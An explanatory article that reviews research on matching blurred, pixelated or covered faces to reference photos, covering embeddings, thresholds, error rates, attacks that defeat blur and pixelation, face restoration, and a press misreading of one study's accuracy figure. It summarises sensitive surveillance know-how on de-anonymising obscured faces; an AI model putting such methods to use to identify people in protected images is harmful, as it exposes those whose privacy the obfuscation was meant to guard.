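# Face recognition from few reference photos when the face is blurred or partly hidden

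## How does a system match an obscured face to a reference photo?

Face recognition software compares a face in one image with faces in stored images to establish whose face it is. Passport and licensing offices use it to find people who apply twice under different names, police use it to look for suspects, and social media companies use it to tag people in photos. The technique improved greatly in the 2010s. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) report in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that developers credit the gains to deep neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled photos which pixel patterns distinguish people. Their report is part of a long-running series of tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measures mostly commercial systems on photos the developers never see.

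The best systems now make very few errors on good portraits. An obscured face is harder to match because blur, pixelation, a black box or a covering hides some or all of it, and the searcher may have only a few clear photos of the person. The *probe* is the photo or video frame of the person to identify. The system compares it with *reference photos*, which are stored photos of known people. The *gallery* is the set of people the system searches, along with their reference photos, and anyone with at least one reference photo in it is *enrolled*.

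### One search, step by step

A search begins with detection. A program scans the image for faces, draws a box around each one and marks five points on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. If it finds no face, the search ends. *CipherFace* (2025) cites an estimate that detection contributes up to 42% of a system's performance and alignment, the next step, another 6%. These shares must depend on the photos and detectors used, but they matter for obscured faces because blur and coverings interfere with detection too.

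Alignment rotates and scales the face until the five points sit at standard positions, then cuts out a small square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a widely used recognition method, uses squares of 112 by 112 pixels. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring mass gatherings, still uses the same size.

A neural network then turns the square into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (512 of them in ArcFace) that works like a position on a map. Photos of the same person should lie close together, and photos of different people far apart. The network learns this in training, when its last layer holds one direction for each person in the training set. Training pushes each photo's embedding towards the direction of the right person. Deng and colleagues make this harder by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a photo's embedding and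 its own person's direction, so the network has to pack each person's photos more tightly. After training, they discard the last layer and with it the list of training identities, so the remaining network can process the face of someone who was not in the training data.

The system computes the embeddings of all reference photos in advance. When a probe arrives, it compares the probe's embedding x with each stored embedding y, usually by cosine similarity:

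S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Some systems use a distance instead. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network so that the squared distance between two embeddings is small for the same person and large for different people. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2S, so both measures rank the candidates in the same order. In one illustration, Schroff and colleagues give a squared distance of 1.1 as a dividing line, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45.

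In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critical essay on face recognition, Da Hora (2026) tracks how much information each step discards. A surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to five points, then to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to one score. Da Hora objects that institutions then treat closeness between two lists of numbers as identity. The score does carry very little information about its causes, whether or not one accepts the essay's wider case for abolishing the technology. Grother and colleagues warn that a low score can come from two different people or from a poor photo of the same person, and that the algorithms are not built to rule anyone out. This ambiguity is present in almost every search with an obscured face.

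The system then ranks the enrolled people by their scores, and it may apply a *threshold*, the score below which it reports no match. If a person has several reference photos, it can keep the best score or average their embeddings before scoring. Developers have to choose the threshold, and their choices vary. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system built on ArcFace embeddings, returns a match above a cosine similarity of 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, which also uses ArcFace embeddings, requires 0.72, a value its developers chose by testing 200 pairs of photos with crowd-like lighting and partial covering. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold that suits clear probes can be badly wrong for blurred ones.

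Police investigations often do not use a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, and a human examiner looks through them for a possible lead.

### A small example

Suppose the gallery holds three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, and a blurred probe scores 0.41 against Ana, 0.38 against Ben and 0.22 against Carla. In a *closed-set test*, where every probe shows an enrolled person, the system returns Ana, the highest scorer. If the probe shows Ana, the search counts as a full success, even though Ben scored only 0.03 lower.

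A system with a threshold of 0.5 reports no match for the same three scores. If the probe shows Ana, this is a miss. If it shows Dina, who is not enrolled, "no match" is correct, whereas the closed-set rule would have identified her as Ana. An *open-set test* includes probes of people who, like Dina, are not enrolled. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would return Ana as the first candidate and Ben as the second, which recovers the match if the probe shows Ana but gives two wrong names if it shows Dina.

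### The older design: choosing from a fixed list

Several well-known studies of blurred faces trained a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one entry on a fixed list of people, instead of searching a gallery of embeddings. The networks in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) have one output per person, with 40 outputs for one collection of faces and 530 for another. A final step converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The list has no option for "somebody else", so Dina's photo would receive one of the names on it.

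*Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) trained a separate small classifier for each person from that person's tagged photos. The task is broader than face recognition because the classifiers also use the body and the surrounding scene. The study assumes that someone has already located every head.

A classifier is trained on the reference photos, so adding a person to the list requires more training. An embedding system only stores the photos, and can enrol a new person by running the network once on a single photo. Deng and colleagues add that ordinary classifier training produces features that distinguish the people on the list well enough, but don't distinguish faces well enough for open-set use.

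Embeddings alone do not stop a system from always naming someone. Grother and colleagues note that a system that returns a fixed number of candidates gives a false positive for every person who is not enrolled. To avoid this, the system must be able to return no candidates, usually by applying a threshold.

### One pair or a whole gallery

*Verification* compares one pair of photos and accepts or rejects the claim that they show the same person, as when a traveller's face has to match a passport. *Identification* compares the probe with everyone in the gallery and ranks the results. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests both tasks with the same cosine scores, but the risk of error differs a great deal between them, because every additional enrolled person is another chance of a false match. If a single comparison of two different people wrongly passes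 the threshold with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, then a search through N people produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is roughly N times p while the result stays small. An error rate of one in a million per pair, excellent for a passport gate, becomes about 1% per search in a gallery of 10,000 people and about 63% in a gallery of a million.

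A high verification score is therefore weak evidence that a system will perform well in a search. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years the standard academic benchmark, tests verification on pairs of photos. Grother and colleagues call it easy because it tolerates a very high rate of false matches.

### What the error rates count

Three fractions describe the results of identification tests.

| Measure | Searches that count | Out of |
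|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 accuracy | The right person comes first | All searches for enrolled people |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | The right person is missing from the candidates returned, or scores below the threshold | All searches for enrolled people |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | At least one candidate reaches the threshold | All searches for people who are not enrolled |

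Rank-1 accuracy ignores the score, so a correct match counts the same whether its score is high or low. It also doesn't measure how the system handles people who are not enrolled. FNIR and FPIR have to be read together, since raising the threshold lowers FPIR but raises FNIR. The right balance depends on the use. For aircraft boarding, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, usually set the threshold so that 1 in 3,333 searches for people not entitled to board would wrongly succeed.

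The same search results can produce different "accuracy" figures. Suppose a system runs 100 searches for enrolled people and 100 for people who are not enrolled. In the first group, the right person ranks first in 90 searches but passes the threshold in only 70, and no wrong candidate passes it. In the second group, 3 searches return a candidate. Rank-1 accuracy is 90%, FNIR is 30% and FPIR is 3%. A developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but counting only matches above the threshold gives 70%, and averaging the success rates for enrolled and non-enrolled people (70% and 97%), as Pangelinan and colleagues do, gives 83.5%. NIST writes in its description of iris recognition, where the same two errors occur, that no single number can fully characterise identification accuracy.

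How a study counts failed detections can also change its accuracy figure. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka count a search as a miss if the software finds no face. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) excludes from its accuracy figure every image in which the detector finds no face or more than one. The choice hardly matters for clear portraits, but when faces are obscured, excluding these images may remove the hardest cases.

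Accuracy should also be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would reach. Random guessing is right 2.5% of the time among the 40 people in the smaller collection of McPherson and colleagues, and 0.19% of the time among the 530 in the larger one. When some people appear more often than others, always naming the most frequent person works better than random guessing. Oh and colleagues calculate that this strategy, which ignores the image, would score 1.04% *within events*, where the probe and the reference photos come from the same occasion, and 4.65% *across events*, where they come from different ones. An accuracy of 15% is thus about fourteen times the guessing rate within events, but only about three times the rate across events.

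*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) observes that most academic work assumes a closed set, while real deployments must handle probes of people who are not enrolled. Closed sets are rare in practice, but Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka give the example of a cruise ship on which every passenger is enrolled.

### How a face becomes obscured

Pixelation divides a face into a grid of squares and fills each square with the average colour of its pixels. Squares of n by n pixels cut the number of distinct values by a factor of n², so a face of 224 by 224 pixels divided into squares of 16 by 16 pixels keeps 196 values instead of 50,176. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail such as the edges of the eyelids but leaves the broad pattern of light and dark. McPherson and colleagues stress that neither method removes all the information in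 the face. A solid black or white box removes everything beneath it, so recognition has to rely on the hair, body, clothes or surroundings that remain visible.

**Motion, focus and distance.** A moving face blurs along its path, a badly focused one blurs all over, and a distant one covers few pixels. Pangelinan and colleagues imitate distance by shrinking portraits to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels, which leaves about six or five pixels between the eyes, and then enlarging them to the standard size, which restores no detail. The 14-by-14 version keeps the same number of values as the 16-by-16 mosaic above, so shrinking and mosaicking can remove similar amounts of detail. Anyone who knows which filter an editor used can apply it to clear photos and train a network on the results, whereas camera blur changes with speed, lens and light from one frame to the next.

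A mask, a pair of sunglasses or a cap hides one region of the face and leaves the rest sharp. A mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, including three of the five points used to align the face. Sunglasses hide the other two, the eyes. A cap hides the forehead and hairline and often puts the eyes in shadow. The detector has to estimate the hidden points, and a wrong estimate shifts the whole crop. Coverings can also make strangers look alike. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka list similar glasses, and hair that falls across the face in similar patterns, among the causes of false matches. In their photos from immigration kiosks, the edge of the picture also hides parts of faces. It often cuts off tall travellers just above the eyes, and sometimes leaves only the upper part of a short traveller's face.

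## Can a machine recognise a blurred or pixelated face that people cannot?

A machine can do this in favourable conditions. A neural network trained on photos with the same blur or pixelation can often pick the right person from a fixed list, even when people cannot recognise the face. A network trained only on clear photos usually fails on the same images. Sharpening the face with software before matching sometimes helps, but some of the detail the software adds is invented.

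### What survives blur and pixelation

Blurring and pixelation both average neighbouring pixels, so differences between larger regions survive, such as how dark the hair is, where it ends, and how bright the forehead is compared with the cheeks. For example, a strip of four pixels running from forehead to hair might have brightness values of 180, 200, 60 and 40. Pixelating it in pairs gives 190, 190, 50 and 50. Many other strips would give the same result, so nobody can work backwards to the original. But the same strip from someone with fairer hair, with values of 180, 200, 140 and 120, becomes 190, 190, 130 and 130, and the two people are still easy to tell apart.

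Choosing one name from a list takes little information. Ten yes-or-no answers can single out one person among 530, and twenty can single out one among a million. Most of the information left in a pixelated face is about lighting, pose and expression, but a small part that differs reliably between people can be enough to identify someone.

*Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), compares blurring, pixelation and solid boxes mathematically. It treats each person as a distribution of possible photos and examines how much two people's distributions overlap once the faces are obscured. Exact Gaussian blur gives every clear image a unique blurred version, so it is reversible in principle and leaves the overlap unchanged. Pixelation can increase the overlap or leave it unchanged. A solid box turns every face into the same rectangle, so the overlap is complete.

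Real software rounds off the blurred values, which loses a little information. Mahloujifar and colleagues could still undo part of the blur produced by two widely used image libraries. They tested this on digits and number plates because identifying real people would have raised ethical concerns. After a strong blur, a program trained on clear house numbers identified 29.6% of the digits correctly, and 55.4% once the blur had been partly reversed. For digits pixelated into 4 by 4 squares, accuracy was 25.9% both before and after the attempted reversal. The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the blurring software and its settings, so the results show the worst case for privacy.

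A machine can recognise a blurred face without undoing the blur. A network trained on clear photos relies partly on fine detail, and when that detail is missing its output is close to useless. If its training photos have the same blur as the photo to be identified, it can only learn from features that survive the blur, and that photo will have those features too.

### The experiments of 2016

McPherson and colleagues tested this on their smaller collection, the AT&T Database of Faces, which has ten black-and-white photos of each of 40 people. They used eight photos of each person for training and two for testing, put them all into videos, and blurred the faces with YouTube's tool. A simple network trained on the blurred frames identified the right person in 57.75% of test frames. The same design scored 95% on the original photos, and random guessing would score 2.5%. The right person was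 among the network's top five guesses in 85.75% of the blurred test frames.

The researchers write that they were completely unable to identify the blurred faces themselves, but they ran no test with human viewers. They also cite an older experiment by Lander, Bruce and Hill in which people still recognised some celebrities in blurred or pixelated pictures, and did better with film clips than with stills.

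The 400 frames in the blur test came from only 80 photos, five from each, so the 57.75% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. Even the low end of that range is far above guessing.

The photos in the larger collection, FaceScrub, come from online articles and show 530 celebrities. McPherson and colleagues cropped the faces, scaled them to 224 by 224 pixels and pixelated them with squares of four sizes. They did the same with the 40-person collection, whose photos are smaller (92 by 112 pixels).

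| Pixelation | Right first guess, 40 people | Right first guess, 530 celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.00% | 75.49% |
| 2 by 2 pixels | 95.00% | 71.53% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 96.25% | 69.91% |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 95.00% | 65.25% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 96.25% | 57.56% |
| Random guessing | 2.50% | 0.19% |

With the largest squares, the network kept about three quarters of its accuracy on the celebrities and did some 300 times better than guessing. Among the 40 people, pixelation made no measurable difference, even though the largest squares left only about 6 by 7 values per photo. (The gap between 95% and 96.25% is a single test photo.)

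These tests used more than a few photos of each person. The celebrity network learned from 60,733 training photos, about 115 per person. The 40-person test comes closer to the few-photo case, with eight photos of each person, but the network had to choose among only 40 people.

Other conditions also favoured the network. Everyone in the test photos was on the list. The researchers knew the method used to obscure the faces and its strength, or in YouTube's case could run the tool themselves, and they trained a separate network for each method and strength. They also divided the photos at random, so pictures of a celebrity from the same occasion could be in both the training and the test set. On the other hand, they obscured the whole image, so the network had no sharp surroundings to use. They also expected a better network to score higher, since theirs scored only 75% on clear celebrity photos.

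### How much depends on matching the training photos to the blur

*Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (Hao, Güera and colleagues, 2019) used the same 530 celebrities to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing how the faces were obscured. The researchers trained networks on clear photos alone, on clear photos plus photos obscured in other ways, or on clear photos plus photos obscured in exactly the same way as the test photos. The table shows how often the first guess was correct for one of their two network designs, on photos of 128 by 128 pixels.

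| Test photos | Trained on clear photos only | Trained on other obfuscations too | Trained on the same obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest Gaussian blur | 0.7% | 15.2% | 81.1% |
| Pixelation, 15-pixel squares | 0.4% | 0.8% | 65.1% |
| Pixelation, 35-pixel squares | 0.4% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

The network trained only on clear photos scored 83.8% on clear photos, so the heaviest blur reduced its accuracy almost to chance. A network trained on that blur lost very little accuracy. Training on other kinds of obfuscation helped against blur, especially for the second network design, which reached 43.0%, but it hardly helped against coarse pixelation.

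The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where squares of 35 pixels leave just nine values per photo. The two network designs still named the right celebrity 37.3% and 32.3% of the time, according to the study's results table, although its text puts the figure above 50%. Nine squares are too few to show a nose or a mouth, but they can record hair colour, skin tone and background, which may be similar across many photos of the same celebrity. The networks also had many examples to learn from, about 120 training photos per person.

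Hao and colleagues also tested a scrambling method that randomly flips the signs of the numbers in which a JPEG file stores a picture. The result looks like noise. A network trained on clear photos identified only 0.2% of the scrambled faces correctly, but one trained on scrambled photos identified 78.4%. Only methods that replace a face with an average or artificial one remained effective. When the researchers blended the faces of ten similar-looking people into one, even a network trained on such blends was right only 5% to 6% of the time.

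Hao and colleagues also tested whether a network could tell if an obscured face and a clear one show the same person. They measured the chance that a same-person pair scores higher than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Training on the heaviest blur raised the result from 0.561 to 0.963. They present this as the more realistic case because pair matching can in principle handle people the network has never seen. However, their test included no such people, because they divided each person's photos between training and testing.

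*A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks* (Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues, undated manuscript, 2021 or later) extended the test to 854 celebrities, with 55 training photos each. The researchers shrank the faces to 64 by 64 pixels and blurred them heavily. A network trained on blurred photos re-identified 692 of the 854 people, or 81%. A person counted as re-identified if the network was right on at least two of five test photos, so 81% is not its accuracy on single photos. A network that got each photo right half the time, with independent errors, would also re-identify 81% of people by this rule.

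The same study found that the attacker doesn't need to know the exact strength of the blur. In a test with 100 of the celebrities, a network trained on clear photos and photos with one strong blur averaged 46% correct across seven blur strengths. Accuracy fell steadily when the test photos had a stronger blur than the training photos.

### Does a strong enough blur destroy the face?

In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) argue that a strong Gaussian blur prevents recognition because it removes all the fine detail in a face, and no deblurring method can restore it. They dismiss an earlier attack by Gross and colleagues because it covered only 275 people and used an outdated matching method, which probably relied on coarse cues such as hair colour or similar surroundings. They do not discuss the 2016 results of McPherson and colleagues.

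The point about lost detail is correct, but the tests with matched training photos show that recognition can work without that detail. The criticism of small collections is also weaker now, because Tekli and colleagues re-identified 81 people from a list of 100 and 692 from a list of 854, about 81% in both cases. The suspicion about coarse traits is harder to dismiss. It fits the result with nine squares well, and traits that many people share should become less useful in a gallery of a million. None of these studies tested a gallery that large.

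Recognition also depends on how strong the blur is. The heaviest blur used by Hao and colleagues spread over about 4% of the image width, and the one used by Tekli and colleagues over about 8%. Dietlmeier and colleagues set the blur radius to one eighth of the width of the face, which is stronger than both if "radius" has its usual meaning in image software. They measured how well software could still follow pedestrians by their whole appearance once the faces were blurred, not whether it could recognise the faces. Average rank-1 accuracy dropped only from 66.7% to 65.5%.

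Mahloujifar and colleagues also criticise the 2016 work for using small collections, few possible answers and fine pixelation. These criticisms are fair for its tests on digits, which have only ten possible answers, but less so for its test on 530 celebrities. Their own results suggest that pixelation works once it is coarse enough. A network trained on pixelated house numbers read 55.1% of digits correctly when each image was reduced to 4 by 4 squares, and 23.8% at 2 by 2. It scored 19.6% when given only the image's average colour, which carries almost no information about the digit.

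### Restoring the face before matching

Face restoration programs turn a blurred or low-resolution face into a sharp one. They are trained on pairs of clear and damaged photos, and recent ones build on image generators that produce pictures from text. They are convenient for a searcher because an ordinary recognition system could handle the restored photo without special training.

A program that works from a single blurred image can't add information about who is in it, because its output depends only on that image and on what it learned in training, mostly from other people's faces. But it can convert the information left in the image into a form that a system trained on clear photos can use.

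Hao and colleagues found that a network trained on clear photos was right 0.9% of the time after their heaviest blur. Restoring the faces first raised this to 36.7%, while training the same design on blurred photos raised it to 79.8%. For pixelation with 35-pixel squares, restoration gave 0.6% and training on pixelated photos gave 32.3%. The pixelated images therefore contained usable information, but restoration preserved almost none of it. Tekli and colleagues found a similar gap, re-identifying 135 of their 854 celebrities when they restored the faces first and 692 when they did not.

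Newer restoration programs produce much more convincing faces. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), a project with Dubai Police, reports that restoring damaged photos with an image generator raised recognition accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5% overall, and from 4.8% to 90.5% for photos with Gaussian blur. The study used photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, deliberately damaged in seven ways.

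There are reasons to doubt these figures. The overall average includes undamaged photos, which scored 100% before and after. The study reports 3,000 people, but every result for a single type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests a test on 21 photos. If so, 90.5% means 19 photos out of 21. The damage was also artificial, and Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that real forensic images usually have several kinds of damage at once.

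On real camera images the gains are much smaller. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, matched faces from an indoor security camera to separate clear portraits. Without restoration, 62.6% of the matches were right. With four restoration programs, used as released, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 64.8%, and two made matching worse. Further training on artificially damaged portraits raised the best result to 70.1%.

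Further training on the real camera images did badly, with results from 3.2% to 62.8%. Das and colleagues explain that these images have no exactly matching clear version. The clear portraits were taken separately, so a program that learns to turn a camera image into a portrait has to change much more than the blur.

Siddiqui and Rafi (2026), in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, asked how many candidate images a system must return to keep the risk of missing the right person at 5%. On surveillance photos of 130 people, restoring the photos shortened the average list from 409 images to 388 with one recognition network. Switching to a better network without restoration shortened it far more, to 227, and adding restoration reduced that only to 226.

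Restoration can also spoil correct matches. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built line-ups of six photos, one of the right person and five of the most similar-looking other people. When they ran the photos through software that turns the head to the front, fills in hidden parts and sharpens the result, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.8% with ArcFace and from 73.0% to 68.7% with FaceNet.

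Restoration lowered FaceNet's accuracy overall because it corrected 42.1% of the line-ups that had failed but ruined 21.5% of the far more numerous ones that had succeeded. The corrections added about 11 percentage points to accuracy, and the new errors removed about 16. Norman and Farid then trained a program to predict which line-ups would fail and restored only the ones it picked out, which raised ArcFace's accuracy to 92.8%. Most of their images are celebrity photos from the web, so the experiment is better evidence about awkward poses than about heavy blur.

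### Is the restored detail recovered or invented?

A face restored from a blurred or pixelated image combines information from that image with details the program filled in, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the result. Many different clear faces produce the same blurred or pixelated image, so the program has to choose one of them. It fills in whatever the image doesn't determine with features that are common in its training photos. Restored faces still match the right person far more often than chance, so Dietlmeier and colleagues' claim that such programs only "hallucinate" a plausible face is too strong as a general statement.

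Developers of these programs say much the same. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a restoration method, acknowledges that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a changed identity would mislead anyone trying to recognise the person. According to *CodeFormer++* (2025), most existing methods trade off how good the face looks against how faithful it is to the person. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) compared its method with rival programs on very poor video images and found that the rival producing the finest detail did not take into account characteristics such as the person's identity and gender.

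The usual quality scores can't detect when restoration makes a face look more like a different person. *LAFR* (2025) points out that this can happen even when the restored face looks clean, so a score based on appearance alone will miss it. For surveillance images, *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that existing collections for testing image quality do not cover how restoration affects faithfulness to the real face.

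More information about the person has to come from other images, such as additional video frames. Each frame may preserve detail that the others have lost. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, 2026) combines several poor frames into one restored face and reports considerably better recognition on two standard collections.

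Another source is clear photos of the same person, which *FaceMe* (2025) uses to keep a restored face from looking like someone else. That makes sense for repairing a family photo, where the owner knows who is in it. In a search it would be circular, because restoring an unknown face with Ana's photos would make the result look more like Ana, whoever the blurred image shows.

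## How many clear photos did the best-known study need?

No fixed number was enough. Oh and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics tested averages of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 reference photos per person. When they used ten photos, many from the same occasion as the photo being identified, their system correctly named 79.8% of people whose heads were blurred. This fell to 41.4% when all ten came from other occasions. The study's most often quoted figure, 91.5%, is for heads that were not blurred or covered.

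### The albums and the people in them

The photos come from People In Photo Albums, a research collection of about 37,000 pictures from personal albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Annotators drew a box around each head, including the hair, and labeled whose it was, even when the person had turned away from the camera. A follow-up paper, *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2017), reports that a face detector found no face in 31.6% of these heads. A "visible" head in the study is therefore one that nobody has obscured, but it may still show no face.

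The researchers split each person's photos in half. They treated one half as tagged, the way users of a social network tag their friends, and used these as reference photos and the other half as probes. Everyone with a probe also had tagged photos, so this was a closed-set test. The researchers first compared designs and chose settings on a separate *validation* set, with 366 people within events and 65 across events. The final test had 581 people within events and 199 across events. Much of the confusion about the study comes from mixing validation figures with those from the final test.

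The numbers of reference photos are averages. An average of 1.25 could mean that three people have one tagged photo each and a fourth has two. "Ten" is also approximate, because the tagged half in the final test held about 11 photos per person within events and 12 or 13 across events.

For the within-events test, the researchers kept the original division of the collection, which often puts photos taken in quick succession on both sides. They call it a proxy for "same event" because some of the photos come from different days. For the across-events test, they inspected the photos and required firm evidence of a different date, such as another season or continent, or a visible change in hairstyle, make-up or clothing. They dropped people whose photos they couldn't divide this way, and people with fewer than five photos in the smaller group.

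### How the system recognises someone without a face

The system starts from the box around the head and cuts out five regions: the face, the head, the upper body, the full body and the whole picture. The full-body rectangle is three heads wide and six heads tall, so a black box over the head hides only one eighteenth of it.

AlexNet, a neural network design from 2012, turns these regions into 17 lists of 4,096 numbers. Five lists describe the five regions, and two more describe the head after the network has had extra training on collections of faces. The remaining ten capture lasting traits such as age, gender and hair colour. A small classifier for each enrolled person then scores the probe.

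The researchers obscured whole heads, including hair, with a black box, a white box or a blur similar to YouTube's. They also retrained the networks on heads obscured in the same way as the one in the photo to be identified. With ten tagged photos from other events, retraining raised accuracy on blurred heads from 23.5% to 28.8%. It added less than one percentage point for black boxes, which leave nothing of the head to learn from.

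A second step links photos within an album. Another network compares two people in the same album and estimates, from their heads and bodies, the probability that they are the same person. The system then chooses names for all the photos together, so that this sum is as large as possible:

(1/V) Σ φ(yᵢ) + (α/E) Σ [yᵢ = yⱼ] ψ(i, j)

Here φ(yᵢ) is the first step's probability that photo i shows the person named yᵢ, and ψ(i, j) is the estimated probability that photos i and j show the same person. The square bracket equals 1 if the two photos receive the same name and 0 if they don't. V is the number of heads, and E is the number of linked pairs. The researchers set α, which controls how much weight the links get, to 100.

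Suppose a probe from a wedding album has a blacked-out head and scores 0.30 for Ana and 0.35 for Ben. The first step alone would label it Ben. Another photo in the album shows a clear face above the same dress and scores 0.90 for Ana and 0.02 for Ben. The second network gives a probability of 0.8 that the two photos show the same person. If all terms have equal weight, labeling both photos Ana gives 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.00. Labeling the probe Ben and the other photo Ana gives 0.35 + 0.90 = 1.25, so the system labels the probe Ana.

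Wrong links spread wrong names in the same way. When the researchers kept every link, accuracy on visible heads within events fell from 91.5% to 67.3%. So they kept only links with a match probability of at least 0.5.

### Results with 1.25 to 10 photos

The researchers varied both the number of tagged photos and the type of obfuscation only in validation and only for the first step, without links between photos. The table shows how often the system identified the right person, by the average number of tagged photos per person.

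| Test and type of head | 1.25 photos | 2.5 photos | 5 photos | 10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within events, visible head | 69.9% | 78.2% | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| Within events, blurred head | 63.1% | 71.8% | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| Within events, black box | 57.3% | 65.0% | 70.9% | 80.9% |
| Within events, white box | 54.6% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 79.6% |
| Across events, visible head | 34.9% | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.4% |
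| Across events, blurred head | 22.2% | 24.3% | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Across events, black box | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Across events, white box | 10.9% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 13.7% |

Within events, going from 1.25 to 10 photos adds 21 to 25 percentage points, whether or not the head is obscured. Across events, the same increase adds 12.5 points for visible heads, 6.6 for blurred heads and 3.3 for black boxes.

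A likely reason is that each extra photo from the same party is another chance to find the person in a similar pose and the same shirt. Photos from other occasions mostly show different clothes, so they add little when a black box covers the head. They still help when the head is visible, because they show the face and hair from more angles.

The across-events figures come from only 65 people, so small differences between them mean little, and the chance level in this group is 4.65%.

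### The final test

The final test ran the complete system on new people. The researchers varied the number of tagged photos per person only for visible heads. Going from 1.25 to 10 photos raised accuracy from 56.8% to 86.4% within events and from 31.9% to 51.1% across events. For obscured heads, they used ten tagged photos per person and obscured either only the probe or every photo of the person.

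| Heads obscured | Within events, first step only | Within events, with links | Across events, first step only | Across events, with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 86.4% | 45.8% | 51.1% |
| Probe blurred | 79.5% | 79.8% | 30.7% | 41.4% |
| All blurred | 79.5% | 79.2% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Probe blacked out | 71.1% | 72.6% | 19.6% | 35.0% |
| All blacked out | 71.1% | 71.3% | 19.6% | 23.9% |
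| Always naming the most frequent person | 0.78% | 0.78% | 1.97% | 1.97% |

The across-events test in which only the probe is obscured most closely matches a search with ten clear photos and one obscured probe. In that test, the complete system correctly named 41.4% of blurred probes and 35.0% of blacked-out probes, fewer than half in both cases. These rates are about 21 and 18 times the 1.97% expected by chance.

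Even these figures depend on photos that a searcher may not have. The person's other untagged photos, about ten on average, were also clear, and the system could link the probe to any of them in the same album. Someone with ten reference photos but no others from the probe's album would have to rely on the first step, which scored 30.7% for blur and 19.6% for black boxes. Links therefore account for nearly half of the 35.0% for black boxes. When every head was blacked out, links added only about four points.

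In their 2017 follow-up, Oh and colleagues tested a stronger system with 1 to 25 photos per person, again on visible heads. With one photo, accuracy was about 67% within events and 35% across events. With 25, it was about 92% and 83%, though the gains levelled off after 10 to 15 photos. The researchers concluded that even a few times as many photos would not bring accuracy to 100%.

### How 91.5% became a figure for blurred faces

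The error dates from August 2016, when the technology site Motherboard reported on the study. According to its article, the system could identify an obscured face with up to 91.5% accuracy from ten photos of the person's visible face, and with 69.6% accuracy from 1.25 photos. Both numbers come from the validation results for visible heads within events, but 69.6% should be 69.9%.

Motherboard probably misread the word "visible". In the study's results, "visible" describes both the probe and the reference photos, but Motherboard applied it only to the reference photos. Motherboard also used a drop from 47.4% to 14.7% to show how much harder recognition becomes across events. Both figures are for recognition across events, and the drop comes from the black box.

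Naked Security's *Faceless recognition can identify you, even when your face is hidden* and Biometric Update's *Researchers develop method to identify people even when faces are hidden* repeated the claim, and both give 91.5% and 69.6%. Because 69.6% does not appear in the study's results, the shared error suggests that the sites took the numbers from Motherboard or from each other.

A second version appears in a 2021 post by the law firm Fox Rothschild, which refers readers to Wired magazine for details. In this version, a system identifies a blurred image with 91.5% accuracy from ten fully visible examples of the face, and with 56.8% accuracy from 1.25 tagged images. Both figures are again for visible heads within events, but 91.5% is the first step's result in validation, while 56.8% is the complete system's result in the final test. Combining them overstates the benefit of extra photos,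 which raised accuracy from 69.9% to 91.5% in validation and from 56.8% to 86.4% in the final test.

The post also ranks a black box over the face and shoulders as the best protection, ahead of a white box. In the study, the boxes covered only the head, and black and white were about equally effective, with white slightly ahead.

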